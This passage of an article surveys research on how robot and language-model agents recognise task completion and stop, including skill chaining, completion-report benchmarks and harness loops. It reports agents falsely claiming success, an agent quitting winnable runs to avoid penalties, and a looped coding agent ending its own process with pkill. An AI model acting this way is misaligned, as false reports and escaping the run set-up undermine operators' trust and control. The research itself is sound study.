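With OpenVLA-OFT, Causeway did slightly better than moving the robot directly into position, so the 49.4% isn't an upper limit. A hand-designed controller that turned the wrist and then moved the arm reached 48.0%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from moving the arm into position by a sensible route. A simpler version of Causeway, which adjusted π0.5's final actions instead of its activations, reached only 26.6%.

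Causeway also helped on a real robot arm. Wang and colleagues tested seven pairs of tasks, such as putting corn in a drawer and then a bowl on a plate, with five trials per pair. The robot succeeded in 6 of 35 trials when it was given only the new instruction after finishing the first task, and in 29 of 35 with Causeway.

None of these scores measures whether the first task's result remained in place, because a trial counts as a success if the second goal holds at any step. In two of the real-robot pairs, the robot puts a bowl in one place and then moves it to another, so the second task necessarily undoes the first. But the corn should stay in the drawer while the robot moves the bowl, and the reported success rate would be the same if the corn came out.

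### Training a skill to finish where the next can begin

Causeway corrects a bad finishing position after the robot has reached it. Researchers have also tried to train robots to finish in better positions, mainly in work on skill chaining, which means running separately trained policies in sequence. A skill's initiation set contains the states from which it can succeed, and its termination set contains the states in which its successful runs end. A chain works reliably if every state in one skill's termination set is also in the next skill's initiation set.

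One approach is to train each skill to handle the states in which the previous skill ends. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* why this gets harder as the chain grows. A skill that starts from more varied states tends to end in more varied states, and the next skill has to handle all of them. In their simulated furniture assembly, a robot can attach one table leg while pushing the other parts out of reach.

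Their method therefore also rewards a skill for ending in a state that suits the next one. For each skill, they train a discriminator, a network that compares two groups of states. The first group contains states from which the skill has succeeded, and the second contains states in which the previous skill ended. The network's output D(s) should be close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second, so training minimises

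E[(D(s_start) − 1)²] + E[D(s_end)²]

where s_start comes from the first group and s_end from the second. If p_start and p_end are the frequencies of a state in the two groups, the best possible output is

D(s) = p_start(s) / (p_start(s) + p_end(s))

A state that is three times as common among good starting states as among the previous skill's final states would get 0.75. The previous skill, number i in the chain, then receives this output as an additional reward when it succeeds:

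R = λ₁ × (task reward) + λ₂ × (imitation reward) + λ₃ × D_{i+1}(s), with the last term only in a successful final state

With this term, a robot can get more reward for setting a cup squarely on its saucer than for leaving it teetering on the rim, even though the episode still ends at success.

Lee and colleagues compared this with a method that only trained each skill to handle the previous skill's final states. The success rate rose from 0% to 56% for assembling a whole chair and from 59% to 87% for a table.

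The additional reward protects only what the next skill needs. If the robot knocks over a cup that plays no part in the next skill, and that skill still succeeds, the state with the fallen cup joins the good starting states and the discriminator learns to accept it. The last skill in a chain gets no additional reward, since no skill follows it. Shukla and colleagues point out that such methods have been used for tasks with a fixed order, such as furniture assembly.

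Household chores can come in many orders, so Shukla and colleagues had every skill end with the arm at rest and most begin in that same pose. Placing is an exception because the robot must already be holding something, so they start it from grasps that their trained picking policies produced. In their longer chores, the robot teleports to its next location instead of driving there, and its arm starts in the same range of poses as in training, which makes the transition easier than it would be on a real robot.

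This standardises the arm's position but not the state of the room. In the grocery chore, the robot takes two objects out of the fridge, and its completion rate dropped sharply at the second. Shukla and colleagues attribute this to the robot disturbing other items while taking out the first. A good arm pose couldn't make up for the changed scene, as in the experiment where Wang and colleagues moved the arm directly into position.

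However, these chores fail mainly because the individual skills are unreliable, not because of handoffs. In the tidying chore, the robot has to pick up and place five objects. In the training layouts, picking succeeded 81.75% of the time and placing 65.77%, so even if the skills never interfered, the chance of completing all ten steps would be (0.8175 × 0.6577)⁵, or about 4.5%.

Returning the arm to a neutral pose can even make the next skill harder, if that skill was trained to start from a different pose. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning*, the skills came from recordings of complete tasks, and the training data for each skill included the end of the previous one. In one task, the robot opens a box, takes out a peg and inserts it into a hole. The skill for taking out the peg failed when the researchers started the robot with the box already open and the arm in its home position, rather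 than where opening the box would have left it.

A chain also needs a rule for when one skill should stop and the next should start. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues compared three such rules in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), using systems in which a planning model gives short instructions to a VLA. The planner took back control at fixed intervals, when a success detector reported that the instruction was complete, or after a time the planner had estimated in advance. The success detector performed consistently well, even with moderate errors, while the planner's estimates performed worst. When fixed intervals were too long, the robot ran out of time on tasks with several steps, and Hu and colleagues recommend intervals of about 4 to 8 seconds. They measured success on the whole task, so their results don't show how often a robot damaged its finished work while it waited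 for the next instruction.

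## Recognising that the task is done and stopping

In the robot systems that Hu and colleagues compared, a separate success detector could decide when a skill had succeeded. Many language-model agents have to decide this themselves, and they end the run by calling a function or sending a final report (though some run inside an outer loop that restarts them whenever they stop). These agents have to complete the task, recognise that it is complete, and then stop. A score based only on the final state of the world can't show whether an agent recognised that it had succeeded or whether it stopped.

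*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes two timing errors in its catalogue of agent failures. An agent can carry on after the task is complete (missed termination) or stop before it is (premature termination). Over-verification is a form of missed termination.

### Completing a task without reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark that scores the state of the world and the agent's final report separately. The agent moves through a simulated house and sees one first-person camera image per step. It gets no signal that an action has worked or that the task is complete. It can walk, turn, look up or down, click on an object to act on it, or send a report, which ends the run. If it never reports, the run ends when it reaches the task's step limit, which ranges from 5 to 40, or makes too many invalid actions.

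The agent's report contains a result, such as "success", "fail" or "open", which a program compares with the hidden state of the simulator. The first score, world-state completion, requires the goal to hold when the run ends. The second, benchmark success, also requires the agent to have ended the run with a matching report. If an agent turns on a lamp as asked but then wanders around until the run reaches its limit, it achieves world-state completion but not benchmark success.

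Chen and colleagues ran 20 models on the same 1,000 episodes, 125 for each of eight kinds of task. Some tasks require a single click on a visible object, and others require the agent to clear an obstacle first. In one kind, the agent only has to look at an object and report its state, such as whether a microwave is open or closed. These are the results for five of the models, as numbers of runs out of 1,000:

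| Model | Goal held at the end | Goal held and report correct | Goal held but no report | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 189 | 166 | 153 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

Doubao and InternVL completed almost the same share of tasks (40.4% and 39.9%), but their benchmark success rates differed by 19.7 percentage points. InternVL met the goal in 399 runs but sent no report in 201 of them. After first meeting the goal, it mostly kept navigating.

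InternVL often failed to report correctly even when it only had to click on a visible object and report, so task length or difficulty doesn't explain the failure. It clicked on the right object in 79.2% of runs, but both clicked and reported correctly in only 16.0%. It could send reports, since it did so in 28.3% of all runs.

The 201 runs may understate the cost of carrying on. In one kind of task, the agent has to get within 1.5 metres of an object. If it gets there and then walks away again, the goal no longer holds at the end, so the run counts as a failure on both scores. (Search tasks are an exception, because finding the object latches success.)

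When agents correctly reported that they had met the goal, they did so quickly. The average delay after first meeting it was between 0.9 and 1.9 steps across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail. These averages exclude runs without a correct report, and tasks with a five-step limit leave little room for delay. But other tasks allowed up to 40 steps, so the averages would probably be higher if agents had often noticed late that they were done; more often, they reported almost at once or not at all.

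A model can have a small gap between the two scores without judging completion well. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had a gap of only 4.1 points but falsely claimed success in 650 runs. In 88% of those, it had made no measurable progress toward the goal. It rarely failed to report a completed task because it reported completion in 92.3% of all runs. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether it misjudged the scene or used the report as a default way to end the run.

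Benchmark success also depends partly on following the answer format. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model built for robots, scored 94.4% on world-state completion in tasks that ask about an object's state, but 0% on benchmark success. It answered only "success" or "fail", when the correct answer was a word such as "open" or "off".

The standard prompt warned agents not to report success just because it looked plausible, which is another possible reason for missing reports. Chen and colleagues removed those warnings and reran 20 open-weight models, a somewhat different set from the main comparison. InternVL ended 68.2% of its runs without a report, compared with 66.1% with the warnings, so the warnings do not explain its missing reports.

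The way a model is run may matter. In one comparison, Qwen3-VL-32B completed fewer tasks with step-by-step reasoning switched on (30.7%) than with it off (39.2%), but its benchmark success rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. The two versions differ in more than their reports, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning helps a model recognise that a task is done.

### What better feedback changed

Agents might also fail to report because they get stuck against furniture and use up their steps. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave ten models two extra signals after each action. One indicated that the object was too far away to reach, and the other that something was blocking the path. Neither indicated whether the task was complete. These are the changes in percentage points for four of the models:

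| Model | World-state completion | Benchmark success | False reports | Runs with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Gemini completed more tasks and correctly reported nearly all of the additional ones. Qwen3.6-27B gained more in benchmark success than in completion, which suggests some of its missing reports came from wasted steps. InternVL walked into obstacles 7.38 times per run instead of 11.94, but it ended just as many runs without a report.

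The experiment therefore shows that getting stuck can't fully explain missing reports. The evidence is weaker for InternVL, which still hit obstacles several times per run and didn't complete more tasks. The experiment also doesn't test whether telling agents they have reached the goal would fix the problem. VIGIL withholds that information because an agent could just repeat it in its report.

VIGIL can't distinguish an agent that doesn't recognise completion from one that recognises it but doesn't act on it. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, come closer to testing recognition alone. They had language-model agents solve simulated customers' telecoms problems and label each message to the customer with the current stage of the work. A program computed the correct label from the state of the simulated system.

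Several models were unreliable while work was under way, but three newer ones had trouble mainly at the end. GPT-6 Astra labelled the stage correctly at every checkpoint in the middle of a task, but at only 48.1% of checkpoints after the task was complete. Wang and colleagues calculated these figures after removing extra formatting that their program couldn't read. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. Whenever any of the three mislabelled a completed task, it named an earlier stage.

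The models nearly always named an earlier stage until the customer wrote something suggesting that the problem was solved. This may have been reasonable caution, since a human support worker might also wait for confirmation. The models also made errors when the correct outcome was to transfer the customer to a person, which completes the agent's task without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues don't claim that caution caused the errors.

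### A robot agent that learned to keep checking

The clearest evidence of over-verification comes from CaPtain, the code-writing robot agent that Fan and colleagues trained to call finish when its task was done. Each of its requests, up to 60 per run, may look at the scene, measure something or move the arm. Training gave these returns:

| How the run ended | Return |
|---|---|
| Goal holds and the agent called finish | 1 |
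| Goal holds but the agent never called finish | 0.25 |
| Agent called finish but the goal does not hold | −0.3 |
| Budget ran out and the goal does not hold | −0.1 |
| Any other failure | 0 |

Once the scene was solved, each further request carried a penalty of 0.005 and each physical action a penalty of 0.008, up to a total of 0.45. If the goal held for 15 requests in a row without a call to finish, the training program stopped the run and gave a return of 0.25. Without the penalties, missed finishes rose to about 20% of runs.

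Training helped at first. On 240 test runs, the number in which the goal held at the end rose from 133 to 177 by round 300, and the number in which the agent also called finish rose from 125 to 162. Fan and colleagues also tested later versions on 80 runs each. After about round 340, the goal still held at the end in about 65% of runs, but the share in which the agent also called finish fell from about 60% to 44%. The agent was failing to call finish in about a third of the runs it had solved, up from about one in thirteen. It used up its requests measuring, observing and comparing objects in scenes that were already solved. The researchers therefore released the version from round 300.

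The extra checks seem to have done little damage to the results, since success at end stayed flat. They mainly wasted time and meant that the robot never declared itself done. The problem also appeared on robots that the agent hadn't trained with. In the RoboTwin simulator, the version from round 400 called finish in only 13 to 15 of 250 runs. Even GPT-6 Astra, which Fan and colleagues did not train, had the problem when it used the same software. It met the goal in 68.5% of 600 runs, but both met the goal and called finish in only 58.5%.

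### Why training did not correct the checking

Fan and colleagues trace the problem to three features of the training. A missed finish still earned a reward of 0.25, the penalty for activity after success was capped, and the network that assigned credit did not distinguish between stopping and continuing.

That network, called the critic, reads the simulator's hidden state and predicts the probability V that the goal will hold when the run ends. The agent never sees this prediction. Each request except the last gets credit for how much it changes V, while the last gets credit for the difference between the return R and V:

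credit = cost + V(after) − V(before), for every request except the last

credit = cost + R − V(before), for the last request

In a solved scene, the critic predicted a value close to 1. Ignoring the small penalties, looking at the scene again therefore has an advantage of about 1 − 1 = 0. Calling finish earns a return of 1, so its advantage is also about 1 − 1 = 0, no higher than that of checking again.

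A difference appears only if the agent never calls finish, in which case the last request gets 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The algorithm also applies part of this penalty to earlier requests, reducing it by 10% for each step back. If the agent makes 15 unnecessary checks, the first gets only about −0.17 before the algorithm subtracts the run's average.

Like GRPO, the algorithm also compares whole runs that begin from the same state. If all four runs in a group solve the task but only two call finish, the returns are 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.625. Every request in the two runs that called finish gets +0.375, and every request in the other two gets −0.375. This favours finishing, but it gives the call to finish no more credit than the grasp twenty requests earlier.

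The cap on the penalty probably mattered less than the size of the penalty. An agent that only looked at a solved scene would lose 15 × 0.005 = 0.075 before the training program stopped it. With one physical action in each request, it would lose 0.195, still well below the cap of 0.45.

These features explain why training didn't correct the checking, but not why it increased. The habit may have carried over from earlier in the run, since the same network acts before and after success. Looking carefully before a grasp is useful, and the algorithm passes credit from a successful grasp back to the looks that came before it. Fan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

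Penalising the passage of time throughout the run didn't solve the problem. The formula above uses the same request number in both values of V, so a request doesn't lose credit just because the budget is shrinking. Fan and colleagues also trained a version without this correction for 128 rounds. It used up its requests in 42.5% of test runs, compared with 28.3% for the standard version after the same amount of training, and scored 55.8% instead of 66.2% on the stricter measure of success. They attribute the worse results to credit going to the wrong requests. Requests that only looked at the scene accounted for 19.6% of all credit and blame without the correction, compared with 0.95% with it.

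One suggestion is to give the decision to finish its own training target, such as the probability that the agent both solves the task and declares it done. A solved scene would then have a value below 1 while the agent was likely to keep checking, and calling finish would raise it to 1.

### When another check is worth making

Some checking is useful. In one successful run, the CaPtain agent put a bowl on a plate, moved its arm away and took a fresh measurement. The bowl was 1.7 centimetres from the centre of the plate, within the allowed 2 centimetres, and the agent called finish.

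In an older theoretical argument, an agent that cares only about success would never stop at one such check. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it can still become more certain that there are ten, and because its goal gives no value to stopping, becoming more certain is always the better choice. Bostrom worries that even a goal that sounds limited could lead a powerful agent to use up most of the available resources.

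Another common illustration is the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia* to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Even when the cauldron looks full, there is a small chance that it leaks or that the broom has misjudged the level. Adding more water makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, and the score includes no penalty for flooding the room.

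The argument depends on what a check costs. Suppose a robot has put a cup on a saucer and there is a 2% chance of a fault it hasn't noticed. Each check has a 50% chance of detecting a fault if there is one, independently of earlier checks, and the robot can always repair what it finds. Success is worth 1 and each check costs 0.005. If p is the current chance of a fault, another check is worth making when

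0.5 × p > 0.005

that is, when p is above 1%. After n checks that find nothing, the chance of a fault is

p = (0.02 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5ⁿ)

which gives these values:

| Checks so far, all clear | Chance of a fault | Gain from one more check | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 0.0100 | +0.0050 |
| 1 | 1.01% | 0.00505 | +0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.51% | 0.0025 | −0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.0013 | −0.0037 |
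| 10 | 0.002% | 0.00001 | −0.00499 |

The first check is clearly worth making, the second barely is, and the third isn't. If checks had no downside, every row would show a gain. After ten checks that found no problem, an eleventh would still increase the probability of success by about 0.00001, and an agent that maximised only that probability would make it.

When there is no penalty for checking, more checks remain worthwhile indefinitely only if each check is imperfect and harmless. If a check detected every fault, one would be enough. If each check had a 0.3% chance of knocking over and breaking the cup, the robot would stop after two, because the third would have an expected gain of about 0.0025 and an expected loss of about 0.003. A robot that wrongly believed its checks were harmless would keep making them.

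Checks can also raise false alarms, which the example leaves out. Fan and colleagues examined 274 measurements from 17 training runs and found that the agent doubted or rejected 57 of the 85 bad ones, but also 13 of the 189 good ones. At that rate, if errors were independent, ten checks of a good result would raise at least one false alarm about half the time. An agent that responded to a false alarm by moving the object would risk spoiling a good result.

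CaPtain's late-training behaviour looks like the endless checking in Bostrom's argument, but its reward did not favour it. If the agent finished promptly in a solved scene, its return was close to 1. If it only looked until the training program stopped it, its return was 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175. Even without the deductions, calling finish had a higher expected return than running out of requests unless the agent thought there was at least a 79% chance that the task was unsolved. The agent lost reward by checking, so it was not behaving like an ideal maximiser.

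The critic's predictions are closer to the case where checking carries no penalty, since they estimate only whether the goal will hold at the end. Even by that measure, the agent had almost nothing to gain from another check. An ideal maximiser would act on an improvement of 0.00001, but a network trained on noisy samples could hardly detect it, much as a Go program that is far ahead can't reliably identify which moves lose points. CaPtain is therefore evidence that training can fail to teach an agent when to stop. It neither supports nor refutes the claim that a much more capable agent would check forever if its goal gave it a reason to.

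### Correcting one error can cause the other

An agent that stops too early often claims that the task is complete. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 510 runs, of which 273 failed. The agent ended 43 of the failed runs before the step limit, and in 21 of those it claimed success although part of the task remained. Seven of the false claims came from a task that involved loading bowls into a dishwasher, and in all seven the door was still open. The benchmark scores only the final state and doesn't require the agent to declare that it is done. It therefore penalises stopping too early, but an agent that solves the task and carries on keeps its score unless it spoils the result.

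Circumstances can also lead agents to claim completion too early. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent still needed and told it that another system would handle the remaining step. Across nine models, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was equally unfinished in both cases. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

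Penalties for false claims can reduce premature termination, but they also give an uncertain agent a reason not to finish. Suppose a run has the same returns as in CaPtain, except that a false claim costs F instead of 0.3. If q is the chance that the task is unfinished and further checks would reveal nothing new, calling finish has an expected return of

(1 − q) − F × q

and letting the budget run out has an expected return of

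0.25 × (1 − q) − 0.1 × q

Finishing is the better choice when q, the agent's doubt that the task is done, is below 0.75/(0.65 + F). This threshold is 79% when F is 0.3 and 2.4% when F is 30. With F at 30, an agent that can't reduce its doubt below 3% should let the budget run out, even though at 3% doubt it would have completed the task in 97 of 100 cases.

Penalising missed termination too heavily causes agents to claim success too readily. If running out of budget on an unfinished task is penalised as heavily as a false claim of success, the agent does better to call finish whenever there is any chance, however small, that the task is complete.

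The results from Fan and colleagues show a small shift of the first kind. Between the start of this training and round 300, false finishes fell from 17 to 5 in 240 test runs, while missed finishes rose from 8 to 15. The rise was partly because the agent solved more tasks and so had more chances to miss a finish. The share of solved runs without a finish rose only from 6.0% to 8.5%, and the count is noisy, having been 21 at round 292. Total timing errors fell from 25 to 20, so reducing one kind doesn't have to increase the other by the same amount. Judging more accurately whether the task is done can reduce both.

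The right correction also depends on which error an agent tends to make. Chen and colleagues recalculated the agents' scores as if every run had ended with a report of success. InternVL's benchmark success would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, because it had completed many tasks without reporting. Claude Sonnet 4's would have fallen from 21.1% to 16.0%, because it already reported in most runs and a report of success is always wrong on tasks that ask whether something is open or closed.

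In one experiment, Fan and colleagues replaced the critic with a predictor that read the policy's internal state. From about round 70, the agent began to end failing runs by stopping without calling finish. This avoided both penalties, since it scored 0, whereas running out of budget scored −0.1 and a false finish −0.3. By round 92, the agent was quitting in 187 of 256 runs, and the number that used up the budget had fallen from 150 to 2.

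It then began to quit runs it could have won, and by round 128 it solved nothing. Two other versions with the same returns kept the original critic and didn't learn to quit, so the returns alone didn't cause this collapse. The new predictor estimated only success, not costs or penalties, so among failed runs, the ones the agent quit earliest received the least blame.

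## Language-model agents kept running after the work is finished

Some developers run a second program that restarts an agent whenever it stops, so even an agent that recognises its success and stops may have to continue. The extra steps then come from how people run the agent, however well the model has learned to stop.

### Two loops

A coding agent runs in a loop of tool calls, such as reading a file or running tests, and the loop ends when the model replies without requesting another call. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), the software developer Armin Ronacher distinguishes this agent loop from a harness loop that runs outside it. When the agent stops, the outer program (the harness) determines whether the work is finished. If it isn't, the harness can add a message to the same session, start a new session or pass the task to another machine.

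The simplest harness reruns the agent unconditionally. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex Horthy (2026) describes the programmer Geoff Huntley's Ralph Wiggum technique, a single line of shell script that feeds a prompt file to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, and repeats this forever. Each pass starts a fresh session, so the model's only information about earlier passes comes from the files they left. Horthy considers this the point of the technique, because it splits a large job into small pieces that each get a clean start.

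Suppose the prompt tells the agent to port a library to another programming language, and pass 40 completes the port. On pass 41, the model receives the same instruction and a folder that already contains the port. The best response is probably to check the work and change nothing, but the prompt doesn't include that option.

Other harnesses have a stopping condition. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for its Claude coding agent, blocks the agent's attempt to end the session and resends the prompt. The loop stops when the model outputs an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or when it reaches a limit, which is 10 passes in Anthropic's example. Because the model decides when to output the phrase, an agent that is bad at recognising completion will be bad at ending this loop too. The limit works regardless, but if the agent completes the task on pass 3 and never outputs the phrase, it will run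 seven more passes.

Some harnesses use a second model to judge the work. Ronacher points out that the judgement needn't be objective, only useful enough to drive another iteration. That is a low standard for a judgement that also has to end the loop. A judge that can always suggest an improvement helps while the project is unfinished, but it will keep the loop running after the work is done.

### What agents did after finishing a port

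In August 2025, for a project called RepoMirror, Horthy and a co-author ran coding agents in such a loop overnight to reproduce existing software. The project's software package, *simonsays*, lists examples such as a TypeScript version of browser-use and a Python version of a toolkit from Vercel.

*We put a coding agent in a while loop* (2025), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, quotes a first-hand account of agents whose loop kept running after they had finished their work. Most of the agents wrote extra tests or kept updating their to-do file to clarify how "done" they were. One agent worked out that it was stuck in an infinite loop and ended its own process with pkill, a command that shuts down running programs.

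This is an anecdote from a few runs. "Most" is the account's wording rather than a measured rate, and the quoted passage doesn't show whether the extra passes left the ports better or worse. But the behaviour makes sense given the set-up. An agent with no porting left to do can add tests and notes without touching the port. It can't end the loop by stopping, because stopping triggers the next pass. Even pkill may not have been enough, since the loop would launch a new agent unless the command also shut down the loop.

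The extra work also costs money. Running one agent cost about $10.50 an hour, so leaving it on for eight hours after it finished would cost about $84. The whole project cost a little under $800 and produced about 1,100 commits, or saved sets of changes.

Longer runs may produce more than extra tests. Horthy recalls Huntley describing "overbaking", in which a loop left running too long produces bizarre results, such as added support for post-quantum cryptography. This evidence is also anecdotal, and Horthy reports it second-hand.

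In Ronacher's experience, models respond to a local failure by adding a local defence, such as a fallback for bad data, when a better design would prevent the bad data from existing. If every pass adds another defence, the program gradually becomes harder to understand while appearing more robust. He finds loops very effective for porting code, testing ways to make programs faster and scanning for security flaws, where the result is either a mechanical translation or something nobody needs to keep. He has had little success with them on code he cares about. This is one developer's judgement, which he says partly reflects his taste and his wish to understand the code he ships.

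### When another pass helps

Whether extra passes harm a result depends on how often they break something and how often they repair something. Suppose another pass breaks a working port with probability b and repairs a faulty one with probability r. If p is the chance that the port works now, the chance after another pass is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

This is higher than p only when

p < r/(r + b)

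If another pass has a 2% chance of breaking a working port (b) and a 30% chance of fixing a broken one (r), the threshold is about 94%. Above that, another pass makes the port less likely to work. With the same agent and prompt, one more pass raises an 80% chance of working to 84.4% but lowers a 99% chance to 97.3%.

The harness can lower b by running the tests after every pass and restoring the previous version if any fail. This protects whatever the tests cover. It wouldn't prevent the decline Ronacher describes, because code can become harder to understand without failing a test.

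Developers can also run fewer passes. Horthy once ran an agent in a loop to make a codebase meet a written set of standards. After six hours the agent claimed to be finished, and he stopped the loop himself. His team now runs such jobs once a night and merges the small changes. These nightly runs maintain the result, and they should change little if the code still meets the standards.

### Agents that never had a task

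*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gives better data on a slightly different situation, in which agents run in a similar outer loop but have no task. The prompt told each agent that it could do what it wanted, and the program called it again whenever it completed a response. The agent's final message in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. It could also store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who gave only minimal replies. Six models each did three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs.

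Szeider sorted the runs into three groups. In seven, the agent set itself a project and carried it out. In four, it designed experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Ideas about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
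| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent began by reading about ant colonies. By the fifth cycle it had invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent trail on bad routes, and by the ninth it had written a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so in the last cycle it checked the code by hand and found four bugs. In one Gemini run, the agent predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and spent the final cycle revising the experiment.

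None of the 18 agents settled into doing nothing, but the prompt discouraged that by describing the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and requiring it to proactively choose what to explore. Each model also had only three runs, at low temperature settings that make output less random and could make repeated runs more alike. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, since Grok 4 ran at a temperature of zero and still fell into a different group each time.

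Szeider's agents differ from an agent that has finished a task, which still has its original instruction, a folder of completed work and perhaps a completed to-do list. The RepoMirror agents mostly stayed close to their completed work, whereas Szeider's agents had to invent something to do. They also had no finished result to spoil, so the experiment can't show whether idle agents damage finished work. A closer test would give agents a completed project and the instruction that produced it, call them ten more times and check what they changed.

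### Loops with no effective limit

A harness can't run forever if it has a limit on passes, time or money. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 public agent projects for loops without such a limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, reads the source code without running it.

1. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stopping rules and limits. This is necessary because many loops don't look like loops in the code. A developer may register a tool in one file and let a software framework connect it to the model.
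2. It builds a graph of these elements and finds the cycles, where execution can return to a point it has already passed.
3. It keeps the cycles that can repeatedly reach a costly step, such as a model call, or add to stored data, such as the message history.
4. It checks whether an effective limit covers each cycle. An exit doesn't count if only the model's output decides when to take it.

This left 340 possible problems. A language model then filtered out the doubtful ones, leaving 74, which two of the researchers reviewed by hand. They confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the projects searched. The true share could be higher, because the program may have missed some loops.

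The fourth step is why a project can have a limit and still run indefinitely. A cap on turns inside one agent call doesn't limit how many new calls the harness's outer loop makes. If each call may use up to 60 turns, ten calls can use at most 600, and a harness with no limit on calls has no limit on total turns.

In one confirmed case, an assistant published by NVIDIA keeps calling its model until the model returns usable text or a tool request. If the reply is empty, the program adds a message asking for real output and tries again, with no limit on attempts. A model with nothing left to do might well send an empty reply, which this program would treat as a failure.

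However, most of the loops that Hou and colleagues found have little to do with finished tasks. The largest group, 17 of the 68, is retries, in which the program calls the model again because something went wrong. Another 16 continue as long as the model requests tools, and 14 are conversations between several agents with no cap on the number of turns. The researchers looked for code that could loop indefinitely and didn't measure how often it does. Their results show that some developers rely on the model to stop and provide no other way to end the loop if it doesn't.

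### Written guidance about stopping

Developers can also tell a model when stopping is appropriate. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It advises Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it partway, because incomplete actions can cause more harm than finishing or never starting. Anthropic also says that Claude is less useful when it checks in more often than necessary on simple agentic tasks.

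The reason not to abandon a task is that stopping early would leave work half done. That gives an agent no reason to continue once a port is complete.

Guidance like this is evidence of what Anthropic wants, but the company acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude might not always behave as the document describes. The RepoMirror runs can't show whether the guidance works, because they took place five months before Anthropic published this version. A test could repeatedly call two versions of a model on a finished task, one trained on the relevant guidance and one not, and compare what they do.

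### Reasoning past a correct answer

The same question arises within a single reply, because a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer and may reach the right answer long before it stops. Researchers have measured how often further work spoils the result.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, let two language models reason until they stopped on their own, then cut the reasoning off after each step to see what answer the model would have given at that point. At each cut, they added a sentence announcing that the model had suddenly found the answer, which made it commit to one. They used questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

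| Model and test | Correct with no reasoning | Correct at the end | Correct at some point | Correct, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

"Correct at some point" corresponds to "success once", and "correct at the end" to "success at end". Qwen3 ended with a wrong answer on 28% of the GPQA questions and 36% of the AIME questions that it had gotten right at some point. For InternS1, the shares were 24% and 46%. Every model still finished with far more correct answers than it gave without reasoning.

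Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so someone who guessed afresh five times would be right at least once 76% of the time. A model's answers at neighbouring steps are much less independent than that, but it still has many chances to guess correctly, because a correct answer at any step counts. Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing should produce more lost answers on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. In their tests on questions with images, the rate was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for open-ended ones. Lucky guesses are also unlikely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, although the competition has only 30 problems a year.

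For the questions with images, a separate model also classified 4,842 cases in which a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Most involved faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and arithmetic errors were never the most common kind. One model was asked what would happen to a food web if the gulls disappeared. It correctly answered that krill would decrease, then changed its answer to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase.

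Stopping sooner isn't a simple remedy. Caldarella and colleagues ended the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row. This cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the share of correct answers lost did not decrease. A wrong answer can also stay the same for two steps, and stopping then removes the chance to correct it.

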